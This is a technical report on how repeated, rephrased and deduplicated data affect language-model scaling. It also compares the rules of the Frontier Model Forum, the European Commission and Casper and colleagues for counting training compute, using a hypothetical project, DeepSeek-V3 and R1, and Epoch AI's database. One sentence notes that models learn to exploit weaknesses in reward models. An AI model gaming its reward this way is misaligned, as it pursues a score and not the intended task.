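| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of the unique tokens | Effective data as a share of tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
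| 8 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 44 | 15.5 | 35% |
| 164 | 16.4 | 10% |

Model G has reached the ceiling, so its 10 trillion tokens are equivalent to 16.4 × 61 billion, or about 1 trillion, unique tokens. By this formula, a model of the same size trained on 1 trillion unique tokens could have reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute.

That result goes well beyond the experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to 182 runs of 1 to 500 epochs, so 164 is nominally within the range, but none of their runs exceeded 900 billion tokens in total. A run of 164 epochs could therefore have had at most 5.5 billion unique tokens, less than a tenth of Model G's. They also left out runs that had clearly got worse from too many epochs or parameters, because in their formula the benefit of repetition can level off but never reverse. The formula therefore probably overestimates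 the benefit of repetition in very long runs.

### When more passes do harm

Researchers have since tried to include the harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The 2023 formula predicted too low a loss at high epoch counts, especially for large models with little data. They therefore counted repeated tokens as fresh in the usual equation and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, this is

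**Added loss = k × R × parameters ÷ U**

where k is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model.

The penalty changes the recommended training setup as well as the prediction. With a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommended. The model based on the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model based on a fuller version of their own formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs and reached a better perplexity of 17.7. The two runs used equal compute and equal unique data but different total numbers of tokens, counting repeats.

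Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a similar effect of model size. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at about 4 for ordinary web text. A safe number of epochs for a small model is therefore safe for a larger one only if the larger one also gets more unique text.

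In about a quarter of their repeated runs that had a one-epoch run for comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text. No formula based on effective data can represent this, because it would require repeated tokens to have a negative value. Chai and Xiong also estimated how many epochs it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

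**Critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (tokens seen ÷ parameters)^0.24**

For Model G, which saw about 3,800 tokens per parameter, the equation gives about 20 epochs. But the experiments behind the equation only went up to 300 tokens per parameter and 361 million parameters.

Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens gain value as the training budget per parameter grows, but Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found an effect in the opposite direction, with repeated tokens losing value as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. Qin and colleagues fitted an equation to one-epoch runs and worked backwards from it to the value of a repeat, whereas Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with measured one-epoch runs. Chai and Xiong argue that working backwards is unreliable because a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in tokens where the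 loss curve is nearly flat.

### Stronger regularisation, ensembles and text diffusion

The harm from repetition also depends on regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text. One common method, weight decay, pulls the model's weights slightly towards zero at every step. When Lovelace and colleagues raised the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the overfitting penalty fell by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, so their limits may be too strict for developers who use them.

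Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with 200 million unique tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, and 8 or 16 epochs depending on model size, the loss fell steadily as they enlarged the model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Extending the curve to infinite size gave a loss of 3.43.

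Kim and colleagues did better with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the projected limit for a single model. They estimate that the best combination of their methods needs 5.17 times less data than the standard approach to reach the same loss. That figure compares two projections to infinite compute, so no training run achieved it. They got a more direct result from further training on mathematical text, where an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model given the standard training on 73 billion.

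Text diffusion models gain the most from repetition because they learn to restore hidden tokens, and different tokens are hidden on each pass. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at 50 epochs and the diffusion models at 500. Using the 2023 formula, the researchers estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones.

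The advantage appears only when compute is plentiful. Earlier studies found that, when trained on a single pass through the data, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both types with a weight decay of 0.1, so the ordinary models did not have the stronger regularisation that Kim and colleagues later found very useful.

The next table applies three values of R\* to Model G. The diffusion row is hypothetical, because Meena was not a diffusion model.

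| Source of R\* | Largest model tested | R\* for Model G | Effective data from 10 trillion tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | 15.4 | 1.0 trillion |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million parameters | About 2 | About 0.2 trillion |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 2.5 billion parameters | About 500 | 8.5 trillion |

All three results are extrapolations, and the two for ordinary models differ by a factor of five. Someone who knows both the tokens seen and the unique tokens can tell that Model G's total overstates its data, but can't confidently say by how much.

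The value of repetition can also differ between stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning on long worked solutions, many passes over a few examples could work better than one pass over a larger set for the same number of training steps.

### Uneven repetition in GPT-3

Model G's developer repeated the whole training set equally often. Most developers instead repeat some sources more than others, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues list five sources:

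| Source | Epochs | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

No single epoch count describes this mixture, because three small sources with 34 billion tokens between them supplied about a third of the training tokens. Dividing the 300 billion tokens seen by the 499 billion available gives 0.6, which would suggest that OpenAI repeated nothing. Dividing by the roughly 240 billion distinct tokens the model processed gives 1.25, which would suggest slight repetition throughout. The published figures also disagree slightly, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes over WebText2, but the published figure is 2.9.

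For GPT-3, the repetition probably did very little harm. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, applied to each source separately, reduces the 300 billion tokens by only about 3 billion. But they tested only repetition of a whole data set, and repeating a small part heavily can do more damage. They cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse, even though the average was 1.1 epochs, lower than GPT-3's 1.25.

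Chai and Xiong compared two runs with a smaller difference in repetition. In the first, half of the tokens seen came from text that the model processed twice. In the second, a third came from text that it processed four times. Both runs had the same numbers of unique tokens and tokens seen, for an average of 1.33 epochs. The loss was slightly higher in the second run, where the repeats were concentrated on less text. The difference was 0.004 bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of held-out text.

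The order of the repeats mattered far more. Repeating one part of the data many times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole set once per epoch. The kind of text mattered too. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, while one trained on books had not got worse. An accurate description of repetition would therefore give the number of unique tokens and epochs for each source, and note any departure from the usual order.

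Developers often repeat specialist text more than the rest of their data, because they have little of it and want the model to learn it well. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that when a small specialist collection is repeated heavily within a larger mixture, the loss on that subject first falls and then rises. The run's total token count doesn't show how many passes it takes for the loss to start rising.

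### Rephrased text

A developer short of text can have a language model rewrite the text it already has. The rewritten version contains different tokens, so software that looks for exact copies counts it as new, although it may contain no new facts. Whether to count the compute used for rewriting is a separate question.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method for Kimi K2 (2025), a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters. Before the main run, it trained an early version of the model on the same source text in three ways and tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

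| Text used | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 over each | 28.9% |

If the versions were of similar length, the model processed about the same number of tokens each time. Counted by exact match, the ten versions contained about ten times as many unique tokens as the original, though they all came from the same source. A single rephrased version repeated ten times produced 3.6 of the 5.2 percentage points of improvement, so variety explains only part of the gain. The rewriting itself seems to have made the text easier to learn from. The experiment used one test, which measures recall of facts and not general ability to predict text.

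Qin and colleagues measured paraphrases by prediction loss. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on web text, together with up to 16 paraphrases of each document in styles such as questions and answers or tables. They then estimated how much fresh text the paraphrases or plain repeats could replace. Their fitted equation gives the following upper limits for models with 20 unique tokens per parameter:

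| Model size | Most that repetition can add, in multiples of the original data | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million parameters | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

By this estimate, a paraphrase is worth more than a repeat for a very small model and almost nothing for a large one. This seems to conflict with the result for Kimi K2, which has far more than 7 billion parameters, but the two experiments measured different things. Text rewritten as questions and answers could help a model recall facts without helping it predict ordinary web pages. The quality of the rewriting may also matter. Qin and colleagues used a paraphrasing model with 1.7 billion parameters, larger than any model they trained, so its paraphrases could contain things it had learned from other text. A much larger model would have less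 to gain from them.

A paraphrase therefore falls between new and repeated data. All its tokens count towards tokens seen, and so towards FLOP. In a count of unique tokens, ten paraphrases of one article would look the same as ten articles unless the developer reported original and generated text separately, with the number of versions made from each passage.

Repeated text can produce different token sequences. Byte-pair encoding normally splits a passage the same way every time, but a variant called BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, so the split changes with each pass. Chai and Xiong found that BPE-dropout made models slightly worse at up to four epochs but better from eight onwards. Between 4 and 16 epochs, the loss rose by 0.22 bits per byte with ordinary tokenization and by 0.05 with BPE-dropout. The bytes were identical in every pass, so counting unique bytes would reveal the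 repetition, but counting distinct token sequences would not.

### Near-duplicates

Web collections contain many copies of the same news reports, licences and product descriptions, often with small changes. A developer who trains a model once on such a collection may report one epoch, even though the model has processed some passages many times. Deduplication removes the copies, but the number of tokens left depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

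Muennighoff and colleagues started with about 178 billion tokens and removed every sample that shared a run of 100 characters with another. That left 21 billion tokens, which they repeated four times to fill a training budget of 84 billion. The collection's unique token count could therefore be reported as 178 billion or 21 billion, a more than eightfold difference. The lower figure understates the amount of distinct text, because two long documents can share one standard sentence and differ in everything else.

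Strict deduplication did not improve the models' scores on the paper's 19 tasks, and any change in scores was small compared with the large change in the count of unique tokens. The tasks did not measure memorisation, which deduplication reduced in other studies the paper cites.

Adiwardana and colleagues used a much looser rule for Meena, removing a message only if it appeared more than 100 times. The 61 billion tokens that the Commission's annex treats as one epoch could therefore include up to 100 copies of the same message. Under the stricter rule, the same run would have fewer unique tokens and more epochs, but the same FLOP figure. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that studies report how they selected their data as well as how many tokens they used, since two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in redundancy. For a count of unique tokens, that means stating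 the deduplication rule and whether the developer counted before or after applying it.

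## Which computation counts: three sets of accounting rules and reasoning models

Generating the rephrased text used to train Kimi K2 took computation that the 6PD rule omits, because the rule covers only the training run. A large project can also include failed experiments, a larger model used to train the final one, and millions of practice answers that the final model generates while it learns to reason. Three published sets of rules define which of this work belongs in a training-compute figure. Applying them to the same records from the hypothetical project below gives totals between 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 22 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

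### The reasoning behind each rulebook

The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), a brief that the industry body wrote for proposals that tie safety measures to compute. It treats compute as a proxy for the final model's capabilities, so it excludes operations that add nothing to that model, such as recomputation. It also excludes discarded branches (versions of a model that the developer tried and abandoned) because they pass no information directly into the final one. Separately trained models count as one model only if the developer combines them and trains the result further.

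The European Commission had less freedom because it was interpreting a law. The AI Act's preamble says that cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve a model's abilities before release, such as synthetic data generation. The Commission considered a complete list of activities to count unworkable because training methods vary and change quickly. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out. Some exemptions are for practical reasons. For instance, developers need not count compute used to generate public synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to tell from other public text.

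The Commission applies this broad rule only to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For models below the systemic-risk category, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so one project can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, are more concerned with evasion, because a law that exempts some kind of work gives developers a reason to move computation into it. They would count all the computation a developer uses for a project, including multiplications by zero that chips perform but that don't affect the result. They argue that the Forum's exclusions would create loopholes, and describe the Forum as representing industry interests. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and also funds Casper and Bailey.

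They make two main exceptions, for open resources obtained free from others and for work done only to reduce risks to society. They also want developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. Compute and cost would have separate thresholds, since replacing human-written data with machine-written data can lower a developer's costs while adding a lot of computation.

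| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded if they contribute only lessons for the developers | Included |
| Private synthetic data, with rejected samples | Silent | Included, with rejected samples | Included under the general rule |
| Training a teacher model | Silent, though the rule on separate models suggests exclusion | Excluded | Included |
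| Training a reward model | Silent | Excluded | Included under the general rule |
| Merged weights | Included if trained further together, otherwise silent | Included | Included under the general rule |
| Recomputation | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Safety-only work | Silent | Testing excluded, training included | Excluded, with a justification |
| Answers generated in reinforcement learning | Silent | Included under the general rule | Included under the general rule |

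A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them. "Silent" means that the rulebook does not mention the activity. "Under the general rule" means that the rulebook's wording is broad enough to cover the activity without naming it.

### One project, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model and uses it to generate private training data. The developer then pretrains a smaller final model, abandons several versions along the way, and finishes with reinforcement learning. The table gives the compute for each part in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

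| Activity | Compute | Forum, narrow reading | Forum, broad reading | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers generated during that learning | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Discarded branches | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
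| Teacher training | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **22** | **6.5** | **9.5** | **9.5** | **22** |

The Commission's total is just under its threshold of 10, while the count by Casper and colleagues is more than twice the threshold. The two readings of the Forum's brief differ by almost half because the brief does not mention generated answers or synthetic data. The project could still be above the threshold under the Commission's rules, because the permitted 30% error allows a true value of up to about 12.4.

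Erben and colleagues would count 8. They include computation that updates the final model or produces training material tied to that model's current state. Answers the model writes during reinforcement learning therefore count, but synthetic data doesn't, because a developer can store it and use it to train other models. They acknowledge that the law's preamble includes synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the preamble.

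### How choices within a project change the total

If the developer published its synthetic data, the exemption for public data would reduce the Commission's total from 9.5 to 8, even though the final model and all the computation used to produce it would be the same. The exemption is sensible for a developer that finds such text on the web but harder to justify for one that generated it.

The total also depends on whether rejected samples count. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. If the invented project kept one sample in ten and counted only those, its synthetic data would contribute 0.15 instead of 1.5. Erben and colleagues object that the same finished example could have taken 10 attempts or 100, so the computation behind it has no fixed relation to its value. That is a good reason not to estimate the computation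 from the finished data set, but a developer that logged its generation runs would not need to.

The Commission counts the rejected samples because the developer needed them to select the good ones. The same argument could apply to discarded models. If a developer trains four versions to completion and releases the best, the other three also made the selection possible. The exemption covers work that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and choosing the best of four finished models does not clearly qualify. If the discarded branches in the invented project were candidates like these, and the Commission treated them like rejected samples, the total would be 12.5.

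In distillation, the teacher model makes the largest difference to the compute count. Epoch AI and policy researchers from Google DeepMind point out that distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission exempts only the teacher's training, so its general rule still seems to cover running the teacher. For Llama 3.2 1B, running the smaller teacher could have taken about twice the student's training compute.

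In the invented project, neither the teacher (8) nor the final model (9.5) reaches the Commission's threshold, though the whole project took 22. Casper and colleagues want to close this sort of loophole, but their rule counts the same computation more than once when a developer uses one teacher for several students. With four students, each student's total would include the full 8, so the four reports together would count the teacher's computation as 32. Casper and colleagues give no method for dividing shared computation.

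Casper and colleagues' count is also not always the strictest. If the developer had downloaded the pretrained model free from another company, they would leave out its 6 units and count 16. The Commission's rule on reused weights would include those 6 units, although its guidelines deal separately with companies that modify someone else's model. To stop developers from exploiting the exemption for open resources, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance in the previous six months.

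Safety training is difficult to separate from other training. Casper and colleagues would exempt training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves a model's other abilities. In the last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek combined rewards for harmlessness with rewards for helpfulness and correct reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), so any division of that stage into safety and capability work would be arbitrary.

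### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a figure that depends on what the developer counted. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

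The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of what the hours would cost to rent, not a record of spending. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and small-scale experiments on the design and data.

Casper and colleagues call this accounting myopic. They say DeepSeek-V3 actually cost much more than $6 million because it relied heavily on distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose development cost DeepSeek had not reported.

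According to DeepSeek's own report, the reasoning examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 came from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" and from expert models that DeepSeek trained for subjects such as code and mathematics. In a test on an older model, data from these experts raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. The report's cost table has no separate line for the R1 model, the expert models or the generation of their data.

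But the teacher probably added little to the cost. DeepSeek built R1 from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, so the most expensive part of the teacher's training is already in the table. DeepSeek has since disclosed the rest, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. Reinforcement learning took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip hours:

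512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip hours.

At $2 per hour, that is about $295,000, or 5% of the published total. Adding it would bring DeepSeek-V3's cost to $5.87 million.

This assumes that the internal teacher was similar to the R1 that DeepSeek later released. DeepSeek-V3 came out first, and its report does not identify which version of R1 supplied the data. An earlier version built on a different pretrained model would have required its own pretraining. The full project may still have cost far more than $6 million. If so, the more likely reason is the research and experiments, which DeepSeek openly excluded and has never priced. The Forum and the Commission would also exclude most of that work.

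### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

In pretraining, the text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write its own training material.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. It then calculated each answer's advantage:

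**Advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the scores, even though generating the answers took as much computation as usual.

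Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about 2P operations, while learning from it takes the usual 6P. With G tokens generated and T tokens used in updates, the compute is roughly

**Reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T**

Generation takes a quarter of the total computation if the developer uses every answer once, and three-quarters if the model writes nine tokens for each one used in an update, as in the invented project. A count of updates alone would leave out the computation used for generation.

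The omission can be much larger. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so the updates were less than 0.2% of the computation. Language models don't usually search this way, but a rule that counts only updates would leave out the search for any that did.

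The Commission's general rule covers generated answers, but its formula can overcount the computation used to produce them. The text counts full passes, but the formula printed below it multiplies the number of *forward* passes by the operations in a full pass. In pretraining, the two numbers of passes are equal. In reinforcement learning, a developer who followed the formula literally would count 6P operations for each generated token instead of 2P. In the invented project, the figure for generated answers would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, bringing the total to 12.5, above the threshold.

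Counting from the chips is no easier. A model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory at each step, so the chips spend much of their time waiting. R1-Zero shows how far the two methods can diverge. Its training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. If the average answer had 8,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), the model wrote about 43 billion. DeepSeek's method also runs each answer through a reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far, which brings the operations to about 10P per token. Leaving out attention, the total is

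10 × 37 billion × 43 billion = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

With R1-Zero's 101,000 hours and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, the chip formula gives 1.8 × 10²³, 11 times as much. An outsider who applied typical pretraining utilisation to these hours would make a large error.

Reward models add computation. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning questions, partly because models learn to exploit their weaknesses and partly because retraining them takes substantial compute, but used them for general requests in the last 400 steps of R1's training. Its helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers of at most 8,192 tokens each. By 6PD, that took no more than 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so excluding it hardly matters. Epoch AI warns that reward models can take far more compute elsewhere, since a developer may generate millions of answers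 to train one. It notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute before reinforcement learning begins. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which it considers an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, and OpenAI does not publish that model's active parameter count, so Microsoft could not simply calculate 2P per token. Casper and colleagues would let a developer estimate the compute behind purchased services from market prices.

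### How much of training is now post-training

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Few developers have published enough to show how that share has changed. In 2025, Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

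| Model | Work counted as post-training | Share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B | Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.001% of the operations in the original model's training | Estimate by Erben and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training as listed in the cost table | 0.2% of all chip hours | DeepSeek |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning on examples | About 1% of pretraining operations | Estimate by Erben and colleagues |
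| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1, and data preparation | 5% of all chip hours | DeepSeek |
| o1-high | Reasoning training | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 20% of pretraining operations | Estimate by Epoch AI |

These shares do not form a trend, because they mix chip hours with operations and cover different work. DeepSeek-R1's share also depends on whether R1-Zero counts as a separate model. If it does, R1's share falls from 5% to about 1.6%.

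Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero, 20% of pretraining compute, looks much too high, though Erben and colleagues also use it. DeepSeek disclosed 101,000 chip hours for R1-Zero, which is 3.8% of its pretraining hours. Even at the H800's full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, or 11% of DeepSeek-V3's 6PD result. The training settings imply an even lower figure. If every answer had reached the maximum length, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 at the end, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens. At 10P operations per token, that is 2.4% of pretraining compute, or about 6% with attention included. At the illustrative 8,000 tokens per answer, it is about 0.5%.

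R1 is almost two years old, so its 5% figure is weak evidence about current models. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four to five times a year. If reasoning training started at a 10% share, it would overtake pretraining in four to seven months at those rates. A developer can sustain this growth only while reasoning training is a small part of its budget, and Epoch AI's estimate does not show how far the growth went.

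### A small addition with a large effect

A small share of compute can have a large effect on a model. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI believes that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Either use of the compute would add the same amount to a total in FLOP.

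The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not said whether it built o1 from GPT-4o or how much compute it added, so both are Epoch AI's best guesses. Also, o1-high writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from using more computation on each question, which measures of training compute exclude.

DeepSeek's data avoid the first weakness because DeepSeek documented both the starting model and the training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. That training took 3.8% of the pretraining hours, not a fifth of the operations, so the case supports Epoch AI's argument more strongly than Epoch AI's own estimate did. However, the case covers only one subject, in which a program can check the answers, and R1-Zero's answers also became much longer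 during training.

Under all three sets of rules, a developer could therefore greatly improve a model on such tasks while barely changing its total. Erben and colleagues would even let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. In the invented project, reinforcement learning used 2 of the 8 units they would count, or 25%, so it would need detailed tracking. R1's reinforcement learning used 5% of chip hours, so it probably would not need detailed tracking.

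### How researchers divide the compute

Two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about whether the reinforcement-learning share should keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fitted equations to experiments on small models, including a family with 20 million parameters, and searched about 400 ways of dividing each budget. It found that more pretraining was the better use of a small budget, but that reinforcement learning deserved a larger share as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* used a simplified mathematical model of training, in which the best share for reinforcement learning rose at first and then fell, and pretraining always received the most compute. Neither result shows what the largest developers do, since one comes from very small models and the other from theory.

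Some researchers already report the parts of training compute separately. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts the compute used for generating answers, updating the model, and an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning. It plots results against total compute, then against compute without the shared pretraining, which is so large that it hides differences between the later stages.

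Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides reinforcement-learning compute into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model, and recommends that papers report all three amounts along with the total. The invented project used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, three-quarters of it to generate answers. If the developer had trained the model on every answer once, generation would have taken a quarter of the same total, and the model would have learned from three times as many tokens.

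## Estimates and forecasts: the Epoch AI database

Few developers publish their total training compute, let alone a breakdown by stage, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. Many come from Epoch AI's public database. According to *Records*, the guide to the database's columns, it contains 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a training-compute figure. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field (*AI Index Report 2026*) and Our World in Data's interactive charts (*Notable AI models*) both take their compute figures from the database.

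### How Epoch AI fills the compute column

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it calculates the number of operations from the model's architecture and training data or, failing that, estimates it from the chips used and the training time. Sometimes it starts from cost, as with Mistral Large, where it combined the known cost of the training run with a cloud provider's price for chips to reach an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

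The guide's example is Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Meta reported 1.72 million A100 chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6PD rule, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³. The database lists utilisation as 41.9%, which would give 8.1 × 10²³, about halfway between the other two estimates.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the undocumented model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models tend to get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

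Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure, possibly because DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture of experts and gets more ability from each operation than a dense model does. All the test models have downloadable weights, but Epoch AI uses the method mostly for closed models, whose developers may train differently. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use to answer.

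### What the columns include

Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision, and for some older models it counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones.

The main compute figure is supposed to cover pretraining and fine-tuning, including the pretraining of any base model the developer started from. Fine-tuning compute also has its own column, but Epoch AI has filled it in for only 260 models, so users can rarely separate the two. DataHub's copy of the database, updated in March 2026, also has columns for post-training and for distillation or synthetic data. In practice, the total can include only what outsiders can estimate. The entry for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's figure for pretraining alone.

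Our World in Data (2026) describes dataset size as the number of unique examples, counted once however often the model trains on them. Epoch AI lists the number of epochs in a separate column, which it has filled in for 22% of models. Estimating compute with the 6PD rule requires multiplying the dataset size by the number of epochs first. Without that step, the estimate for Google's Meena, with its reported 164 epochs, would be 164 times too low. Where the epoch column is blank, the dataset size alone doesn't show how many tokens the model processed.

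### The confidence bands and GPT-4

Each entry has an uncertainty label. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these have been 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so about one entry in ten should fall outside its interval. The label applies to whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a wide interval because its dataset size is uncertain.

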